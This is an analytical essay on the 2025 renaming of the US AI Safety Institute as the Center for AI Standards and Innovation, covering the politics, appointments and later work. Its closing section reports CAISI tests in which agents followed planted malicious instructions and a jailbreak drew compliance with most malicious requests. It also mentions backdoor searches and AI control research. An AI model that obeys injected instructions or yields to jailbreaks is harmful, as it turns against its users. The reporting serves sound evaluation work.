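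Cruz explained what he meant in his opening remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the power and danger of their products, although the existential dangers "are all theoretical". He said their companies then place former employees in the government and in Congress to write frameworks for "responsible" use, and applaud the resulting new bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, a charge Vance had made at a hearing of the same committee three weeks earlier.

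Cruz listed the harms that this bureaucracy was supposed to prevent: disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". He treated researchers who worry about biased hiring software and researchers who worry about extinction as a single lobby, though they have often been rivals. He accepted that AI probably carried some risks worth guarding against now, such as cybersecurity and fake sexual images of real people. He considered these dangers proven, but thought most of what he had heard called "safety" dealt with invented ones.

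The committee rejected several of Cruz's amendments but accepted one that would make the White House science office tell agencies to keep certain ideas out of their AI policies, including that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist. With this amendment, Cruz was objecting to anti-bias work, which the institute's founders had made part of its mission.

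The Republican Party took the same position in its election platform that July. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", according to R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. These two sentences of the platform did not mention the AI Safety Institute, but it had been set up to support the tasks in that order.

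Republican voters do not seem to have demanded this. TIME published a poll from late June 2024 in which 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, favours caution, and its wording made caution sound attractive. Even so, if the public had been split along party lines, the poll should have shown a gap between Republicans and Democrats.

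In November 2024, after the election, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit he suspected of lobbying in the United States without registering as a foreign agent. The international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that week. In his letter, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz pointed out that the Centre belonged to the American institute's consortium. He also thought it had helped to shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. He warned that if the left imported European AI policy, it would import Europe's "censorship capabilities as well", and cited the EU's action against Elon Musk's platform X. Six months later, Lutnick used the word "censorship" about the institute's field.

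### Repeal, resignation and the threat of layoffs

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported. He left the institute in place. It had lost its main assignment but kept its staff and its agreements with companies.

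Obernolte still hoped to codify the Safety Institute. On 5 February he told the House Science Committee that Congress had tried to do so the year before and said, "We're going to try again this year", according to *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025). He planned to use the 2024 name again.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure at about the same time. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quotes her farewell post, in which she praised her colleagues and looked forward to their work on "the science of AI safety". NIST's own director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent director when staff faced the threat of layoffs.

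On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, and they are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants, as Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was barely a year old. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500, out of a workforce that Meyer gives as roughly 3,400. Some had already received verbal notice.

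The threat came eight days after Vance's speech in Paris, and some observers connected the two. A former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short run, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous later. Axios left open whether the administration was targeting the institute's work or just the employees who were easiest to fire.

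The outcome points to the second. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number feared. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that hand out subsidies to chipmakers under the CHIPS Act, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). The government had an easy legal way to dismiss safety researchers that winter and did not use it. Axios' *Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) partly credits members of Congress who pushed back. It also reports that Musk's AI company, xAI, signed an agreement to work with the institute while DOGE, his cost-cutting office, was putting the institute's future in doubt. That agreement is hard to reconcile with contempt for the institute's work.

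### The instruction of March 2025

That month NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists who worked with the institute through its consortium of more than 200 companies and organisations. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a *WIRED* report reposted by EMEA Tribune, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also removed the development of tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from, and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

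The new wording came from outside the field. "Ideological bias" was in Trump's January order, and "human flourishing" was in his party's platform of the previous July. NIST officials were writing the new president's programme into the terms of a research agreement. In the MLex article *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) describes this as Trump's directive reaching government scientists and their public partners.

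This instruction is the best evidence from before June of what the administration took "safety" to mean. It grouped the word with responsibility and fairness, and cut it at the same time as work on deepfakes. None of these was a special concern of effective altruists, many of whom thought that the field paid too much attention to bias and too little to catastrophe. Officials who believed that "safety" was a cover for policing opinions would have removed all of these items, whereas a wish to purge talk of runaway AI would not explain removing the labelling of fake pictures.

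NIST also continued to work on bias but changed what it meant by the term, and its scientists still judged what models say about politics. British ministers had promised the month before that their scientists would stay out of such questions.

However, the instruction went to the institute's partners, and the institute kept its own name for another three months. A list of desired skills also doesn't determine what people do in a laboratory. A chemist testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent can do the same work under either set of terms.

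### Two names in five days

In late May the administration was still planning to keep "safety" in the name. On 29 May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the renaming would come within days, citing two people familiar with the plan. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

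On 3 June, the Commerce Department announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither FedScoop nor Nextgov, two news sites that cover government technology, explains in its report on the announcement who removed "safety" from the name or why. Whoever removed it could probably settle much of the argument about the motives for the change.

The names Center for AI Safety and Leadership (CAISL) and Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) differ by only two words. Somebody seems to have replaced "Safety" with another word beginning with S, and "Leadership" with "Innovation", which looks more like a late correction than a fresh start. The new initials also contain the old institute's, AISI.

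The word "Standards" in the new name may have come from Lutnick himself. At his confirmation hearing in late January, he had praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one the country used for cybersecurity: "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards". Meyer, who quotes these remarks, thought they were at odds with the threatened layoffs, but they fit the June announcement well.

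Officials may also have had a more mundane reason to change the draft name, "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". It begins with the full name of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the statement on extinction which Sunak quoted in 2023, and any official who searched for the draft name would have found that group first. They could have changed it to avoid confusion with the nonprofit or to avoid being associated with it, and the second motive would be closer to the stigma explanation. No evidence shows that anyone in the department thought of this.

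The leak may have played a part by giving people outside the department a few days to object to a name they had not seen before. Axios's sources may also have known only one of several candidate names. Either way, some officials responsible for the institute were still comfortable with "safety" nearly four months after Vance's speech, so a settled policy against the word seems unlikely. More likely, some people in the administration disliked the word, others did not mind it, and someone who disliked it made the final decision.

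### Lutnick's announcement, line by line

The US Department of Commerce listed six groups of duties. The table compares them with the institute's work before June 2025.

| Duty in the June 2025 announcement | Compared with earlier work |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for the "security" of AI systems; help with voluntary standards | Kept, with "security" where "safety" had stood |
| Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept |
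| Studies of American and "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | New |
| Searches for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | New |
| Joint methods and tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Opposition to foreign regulation of American technology; "dominance" of international standards | New; replaces an emphasis on cooperation |

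The second row contains the core of the old institute. Lutnick kept the agreements that gave its testers access to new models and the three kinds of risk they had worked on most. He also told them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Obernolte's bill had asked the centre to study risks on several timescales, "including demonstrable safety risks", and Lutnick made that one item the focus. Read strictly, his phrase excludes loss of control, which nobody could demonstrate in 2025 except in artificial tests. Anne Bouverot had made the same demand for evidence in Paris. But the department introduced its examples with "such as", which left staff some room to study other dangers.

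The third and fourth rows reflect rivalry with China in specific tasks, such as looking for hidden malicious behaviour in an adversary's model. That rivalry explains why officials enlarged the mandate, but not why they dropped "safety" from the name, since checking a Chinese model for backdoors is easy to describe as safety work.

The centre's new international role reverses part of the institute's purpose. Under Kelly, the institute's staff had worked with allied governments to develop common testing methods. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) highlights that the centre now represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign regulators may trust the centre's tests less if it also lobbies against their rules.

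The department's June 2025 list leaves out algorithmic discrimination and watermarking, although Harris had asked the institute for guidance on both. Nextgov reports that Kelly had emphasized watermarking in March 2024. The omissions match what NIST had cut from its partners' terms in March 2025.

The most quoted part of the announcement is Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so this is an odd description of it. "Regulations" makes more sense as a reference to the rest of Biden's programme. Biden had based the reporting duty for developers on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, as Defense One (2024) noted. The Commerce Department had also restricted exports of AI chips on national security grounds, but withdrew those rules in May, a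 few weeks before the announcement, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Lutnick's reference to "censorship" has no such obvious target, and he gave no example. Republicans had been using the word for rules against misinformation, as in Cruz's letter and Vance's Paris speech. The nearest things in the institute's remit were the labelling of synthetic content and the guidance on discrimination. Both are far from censorship in the ordinary sense, but someone who shared Cruz's view of the Biden administration could have seen them as the beginnings of it.

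Lutnick then promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvão (2025), a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, called this language somewhat contradictory. The statement reads as if somebody had added a political slogan to an earlier technical mandate, which would also fit the draft Axios's source had seen.

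That evening Lutnick spoke at a black-tie dinner for the AI industry in Washington. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the host's own report, says that he described "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily. ETCentric repeats a fuller quotation from the trade publication Deadline, in which Lutnick told the guests "You want a place to go" to ask "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He also ruled out government regulation. So on the day he removed "safety" from the institute's name, he described its purpose as checking whether models are safe.

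### A new brand, new priorities or a shield

Reporters who compared the old and new duties concluded that little had changed. Whitford's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* (2025) attributes the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they "equate with burdensome regulation". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the centre's main role as "more or less the same" and places it among several Biden-era policies that Trump continued, such as the use of federal land for data centres. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had endorsed Obernolte's bill, dated NIST's evaluation of frontier AI to Trump's first term, which made the work sound even more Republican.

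Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, disagreed. They argued that "safety" implies a broad commitment to minimise harm and consider long-term risk, whereas security is easier to measure but may be narrower. They pointed to OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House to make the institute a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. Three months later, Lutnick described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact". They had also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. About 94% of those from civil society favoured safety, responsible AI and the public interest, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured acceleration.

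The new center resembles what OpenAI proposed, but this is weaker evidence of the company's influence than some have suggested. The institute already had agreements with the leading companies, so it was close to being their main point of contact with the government before anyone proposed one. OpenAI had also endorsed a 2024 bill that preserved the institute's safety research in detail. The comments show what people wanted from the government, but not why the Commerce Department acted.

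Both sides are partly right because they were comparing different things. Whitford and FedScoop looked at the tests, which survived almost unchanged on paper, while Carvão and colleagues looked at what the tests were for. But "branding" is too mild a word for the change, because the institute, a scientific body, dropped its work on discrimination and synthetic content and was told to oppose foreign regulation. Whether the tests survived in practice depends on what the staff did next. Within a year, Google, Microsoft and xAI had said they would give the government early access to their models so that the centre could review them, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

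The order of events gives some support to the idea that the new name was meant to protect the institute. Its supporters had proposed a name without "safety" in 2024 and had helped save its staff in the winter, and its core duties survived in June. The late removal of "safety" is evidence against the idea. If the institute's supporters in the department wrote the May 2025 draft, which still had "safety" in the name, they apparently thought the institute could survive with it. Whoever then removed the word more likely disliked it than feared for the institute. The new name may still have protected the institute, because "standards and innovation" gave Republicans less to attack.

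Others have since recommended the same tactic openly. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans who want American cooperation to present their projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and to avoid the label "AI safety". This advice makes sense only if Washington objects to the label and what it has come to suggest, not to work on catastrophic risk itself.

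Even Obernolte has moved further from the word "safety". In June 2026 he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call (2026). Under the official title of his 2024 bill, the centre was to study the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, whereas the 2026 title refers only to researching and evaluating "artificial intelligence systems".

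### Effective altruism in the record before June 2025

None of the politicians who shaped the change tied the word "safety" to effective altruism in the main documents. The movement does not appear in the bill by Obernolte and his cosponsors, Cruz's July remarks, the published part of his letter, Lutnick's announcement, or the Republican platform's two sentences on AI.

Cruz's letter is the most telling of these silences, because it criticised the Centre for the Governance of AI without mentioning effective altruism. The Centre began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had close ties to the movement. Two years after the collapse of FTX, a senator who wanted to use the movement's bad name against the safety institutes could hardly have found a better example. Cruz instead accused the Centre of being foreign and of focusing on "left-wing social policy", and gave its interest in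 unemployment and inequality as proof. He also associated the word "safety" with progressive politics in a later investigation of another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, where he put the word in quotation marks and linked it to diversity programmes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

Cruz's July remarks come closer to a common criticism of effective altruists. He complained that believers in "theoretical" dangers had placed their people throughout the government, but he blamed companies and said their motive was profit.

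The House Science Committee had also criticised NIST in late 2023 over a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank. Sumability's *Lawmakers Scrutinize NIST Over AI Safety Research Grants and Standards*, a brief news digest, mentions RAND's ties to effective altruism but attributes different complaints to the lawmakers. According to the digest, they objected that NIST had not been open about the grants, had not held a competition for them, and was relying on a field whose research often lacked evidence and peer review. A person could hold these objections to the quality of safety research without any opinion of effective altruism.

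A dispute inside NIST over Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024 was the only one before June 2025 that was plainly about effective altruism. It was about who should run the tests, and the institute kept its name for more than a year afterwards.

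## Two disputed appointments: Paul Christiano in 2024 and Collin Burns in 2026

### The threat to resign over Christiano

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST were threatening to resign because the four-month-old AI Safety Institute was about to hire Paul Christiano. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models and was known for ties to effective altruism and longtermism. The staff feared that these ties "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity".

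The story relies on at least two anonymous sources. VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the "internal crisis" it reported could have involved many employees or only a couple. VentureBeat published the story before Christiano, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo or the institute's director had replied to its questions. No resignation over the appointment is publicly known.

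The sources also complained about procedure. One said that the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. The order reportedly came from Raimondo. Scientists at a technical agency might resent any candidate appointed this way.

The only expert VentureBeat named, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, sympathised with the staff without attacking effective altruism. He said that NIST's research had always been "highly grounded", and that the agency was now doing unfamiliar work in trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". This objection concerns what NIST was testing, and would apply even if the researcher had no connection to effective altruism. Kaushik also thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's executive order required.

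Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment on 16 April 2024. She named four other new members of the leadership team the same day and called all five "the best in their fields" in NIST's announcement. NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that concern national security.

Christiano still had the post more than two years later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, lists him as the centre's head of AI safety. He had kept both his job and the word "safety" in his title through a change of president, the NIST layoffs of March 2025 and the renaming that June. Officials who wanted to clear effective altruists out of the institute would probably have started with him. The press had discussed his ties to the movement before he arrived, and in March 2025 he had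 been there for less than a year, so he was probably still on probation and easy to dismiss.

He kept his job under the new administration, which is the best available evidence of how it treated a person whose links to the movement were public. This does not prove that nobody minded, because Trump's officials may not have known who he was, or may have thought him too hard to replace.

### RAND, borrowed staff and the money behind them

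The quarrel over Christiano followed several months of press attention to the movement's money in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. In mid-December members of both parties on the House Science Committee complained to NIST about the possible grant to RAND. Their reported complaint was about procedure. VentureBeat quotes journalists' description of RAND as a think tank "tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism".

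In 2024, Ted Cruz sent a series of letters to federal agencies objecting to their use of staff hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The law lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. Cruz feared that these fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who, with his wife, Cari Tuna, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy.

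Cruz came close here to attacking effective altruists in government, since Moskovitz was by then the movement's most important donor. But in the passages quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Cruz blamed "large AI technology companies" with an "anti-competitive agenda". He suspected Moskovitz of protecting investments rather than promoting a philosophy.

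The Examiner published its report on 17 April 2026, ten months after the renaming. The report mostly covers 2021 and 2022, before the institute existed. Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. As a White House official, he used the personnel act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, also from CSET, to help write AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

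These documents show financial and career ties, but they are weak evidence that the donor controlled the policy. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying a White House official. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

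The Examiner's article does not mention effective altruism, although senior officials were already openly attacking the movement when it was published. Its complaint about Biden's staff concerns a company, an investor and a conflict of interest, and does not depend on any opinion of the movement.

### What Sacks said three days before the renaming

The official documents on the renaming do not mention effective altruism, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", discussed the movement at length on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. The episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, came out on 31 May 2025.

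Sacks began by granting that there were "legitimate concerns" about AI, including loss of control and unemployment, but said people were exaggerating them to advance an agenda. He said an early warning from Anthropic about biological weapons had won over Rishi Sunak and led to the Bletchley summit, and that the example behind the warning had since been discredited.

He then described a network in which Open Philanthropy was the "feeder" for many organisations, which he called "different fronts to basically the same underlying EA ideology". He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who had directed Open Philanthropy's grants, was married to Dario Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said the network's aim was "global AI governance", meaning control of computing power, safety regulation and international agreements. That sounded to him like the Biden administration's programme, in which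 he included the executive order, the worldwide licensing of AI chips, the AI Safety Institute and the international summits. He added that powerful members of Biden's staff now worked at Anthropic.

The episode came out two days after the leak of the draft name that still contained "Safety", and three days before the US Department of Commerce announced a name without the word. A senior White House official therefore linked the institute with effective altruism during the same few days that somebody apparently removed "Safety" from its new name. No other known statement from before the renaming supports the stigma explanation as strongly.

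On the podcast, Sacks neither criticised the word "safety" in the institute's title nor called for the institute to close. The decision to rename it came before the podcast, since Transformer was already covering the rebranding on 30 May. No published source shows that he saw the draft or asked anyone to change it, and he would probably have made the same argument if the Commerce Department had dropped the word for an unrelated reason. His remarks show that someone in the White House had a motive for the change, but not that this motive decided the matter. Lutnick also kept the institute's tests for biological risks, a danger Sacks thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

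Sacks's dislike of effective altruism cannot be separated from his other complaints. In the same passage he said that Biden's order had mixed safety with diversity policy and led to "woke AI", and he gave Vance's example of a black George Washington. Few effective altruists had campaigned for such policies. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya suggested a commercial motive, saying that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. Sacks treated the movement as the link between regulation, global governance, diversity policy and Anthropic's interests. An official who shared his view could dislike the word "safety" for all of these reasons, and might not have been able to say which mattered most.

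### From a podcast to the Pentagon

Officials' other known statements against effective altruism came after the renaming, so they show how the stigma grew but not why the name changed. On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In Paris, Vance had made the same argument about incumbents without naming a company. Albergotti, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), summarised Sacks's charge as a claim that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic.

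Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune in November that Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruist billionaires.

The dispute that later affected the institute began over a military contract. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth, the defence secretary, had promised in January that the department's AI "will not be woke". In late February he gave the company until that Friday to accept his terms or lose $200 million, according to Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026).

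Amodei refused. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Pentagon's top research official called him "a liar" with "a God-complex". Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. On 27 February Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). He said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and the dispute went to court.

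The Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of trying to coerce the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and then made a pun on the movement's name. Trump complained that "Leftwing nut jobs" wanted the military to obey their terms of service instead of the Constitution, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*.

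| Date | Speaker | Target | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Sacks | The movement, Anthropic and Biden's policies, including the institute | "underlying EA ideology" |
| 3 June 2025 | | *The institute is renamed* | |
| 14 October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic | "fear-mongering" |
| November 2025 | Sacks | The movement's donors | "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth | Anthropic and the movement | "defective altruism" |
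| 27 February 2026 | Trump | Anthropic | "Leftwing nut jobs" |
| September 2026 | Defense Department | The movement | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |

Anthropic's two exceptions, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had little to do with effective altruism. Civil liberties groups and arms-control campaigners oppose these practices too, usually for their own reasons, and the Pentagon would presumably have resisted the same terms from any supplier. Hegseth used the movement's name as an insult in a contract dispute, evidently expecting his audience in February 2026 to have heard of the movement and to think badly of it. Vance had not used the phrase "effective altruism" in Paris a year earlier.

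### Four days in April

Less than two months after Hegseth's announcement, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. He was out within days, and accounts of his departure differ on who made the decision and why.

The Washington Post reported on 24 April 2026 that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. Guava News listed the story under the Post's headline, *White House fired new AI official after just four days* (2026). According to a summary of the Post's account by Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

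The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, had published a milder version the day before. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell did not mention an order from the White House, though she noted that hiring Burns would have been significant because of the quarrel with Anthropic. The site corrected the article, which had first said that Burns would leave CAISI.

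Later reports are closer to the Post's account. The Associated Press wrote in November that the director "was hired and then fired within days", but gave no reason (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Transformer wrote in July that the White House had "stepped in", and that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it has some interest in how readers see the dispute.

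The two accounts may be compatible. A new director's first four days are mostly paperwork, and a department that has just received an order from the White House has good reason to present the result as its own choice. The Post's account also explains why the department would select a director and replace him almost at once, which the Daily Signal's does not. The Post is probably right about who made the decision. Its account of the motive is less certain because it relies on unnamed people describing other people's reasons.

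The White House may have had to "realise" where Burns had worked, but officials at the Commerce Department had not thought it disqualifying. His LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer, and the officials chose him while the government was in a legal fight with the company. Hostility to Anthropic was therefore not general within the administration, or even consistent in the White House. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to talk to Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

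Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was also a reason to hesitate, because as director he would have overseen tests of its models and those of its competitors. None of these accounts mentions anyone raising a conflict of interest, but the concern would have applied to any recent Anthropic employee, whatever their philosophy.

Dean Ball criticised the removal, and his earlier work advising the same Trump White House on AI would make it hard to dismiss his criticism as partisan. He joined OpenAI two months later, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, but he had no known tie to Anthropic.

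Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. The Commerce Department said he would help America lead the world in "evaluating frontier AI models", so the job had not changed with the director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months.

### The company or the movement

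As far as anyone has reported, officials objected to Burns's employer, Anthropic. None of Hansen, Mitchell or the Associated Press connects him with effective altruism. Christiano had well-known ties to the movement and had not come from Anthropic, and he kept his post. If the administration had been screening for links to effective altruism, one would expect Christiano to have lost his post and Burns to have kept his.

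This comparison is limited because a director is more visible than a technical specialist, and the White House had more reason to care who filled the post. Christiano also already had his job when the fight with Anthropic began, and an administration may tolerate an employee it would never have hired. Two cases are too few to rule out that a candidate with strong ties to the movement and none to Anthropic would also have failed.

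In 2026, Axios also reported that the White House had at one point considered an executive order directed at Anthropic. In June, when a separate dispute had taken Anthropic's newest models offline, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to personalities. A White House official told the reporters that the Pentagon quarrel was unrelated, but that Anthropic's poor communication had been unhelpful in both disputes. Axios added that the Pentagon quarrel was also partly due to people disliking their counterparts.

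Some officials may not have distinguished between Anthropic and the effective altruism movement. Sacks had described the company as part of an effective altruist network, and Hegseth treated its terms of service as an expression of the movement's beliefs. An official who thought this way would distrust a former Anthropic researcher for ties to both. Sacks had left the AI post before Burns was removed. He reached the limit on his days of service in March and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). No published account gives him a part in the removal, though Transformer lists him among the people who influenced the White House's decisions about Anthropic's models that summer.

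The two cases show that a person's associations could cause trouble at the institute under both Biden and Trump. They are much weaker evidence that the institute's name mattered. The complaints about Christiano came from inside a Democratic administration that had chosen the word "safety" and kept it. Burns lost his job even though the word had been removed ten months earlier.

Burns's selection may be more informative than his removal. Less than a year after the renaming, the Commerce Department, still under Lutnick, offered the directorship to a researcher from the company most closely identified with AI safety. If the Post is right, only an intervention from outside the department stopped him. If Commerce officials had dropped "safety" from the institute's name to keep such people at a distance, they probably would not have chosen one of them to run it.

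## What the American institute did under its new names

### The tasks of July 2025

Seven weeks after Lutnick announced the new name, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave CAISI a good deal more to do. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts 17 tasks for the centre. Four of them show best what the administration wanted from it:

- test frontier models, together with their developers, for risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons;
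- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems;
- study Chinese models for censorship and for repetition of Communist Party talking points;
- help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness.

The first task was the old institute's main work, and the next two followed from Lutnick's statement. The fourth is more surprising, because it involves two fields that grew largely out of the worry about losing control of AI. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model, and AI control researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it misbehaves. The White House justified the programme on defence grounds, since commanders cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

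In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The administration therefore cut work on bias and speech and ordered more research on control in the same summer that it dropped "safety" from the institute's name. These decisions are consistent with officials objecting to "safety" because it suggested censorship and social policy, but hard to reconcile with a wish to get rid of everything that worried effective altruists.

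### Testing Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American AI. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.

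The staff also tested how easily an attacker could misuse the models. In one test, they planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model dropped the user's task and followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

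The institute had done most of this kind of work before. In November 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name, it measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cyber skills and the strength of its safeguards. The count of party narratives was new, and it required government scientists to judge which political statements were misleading.

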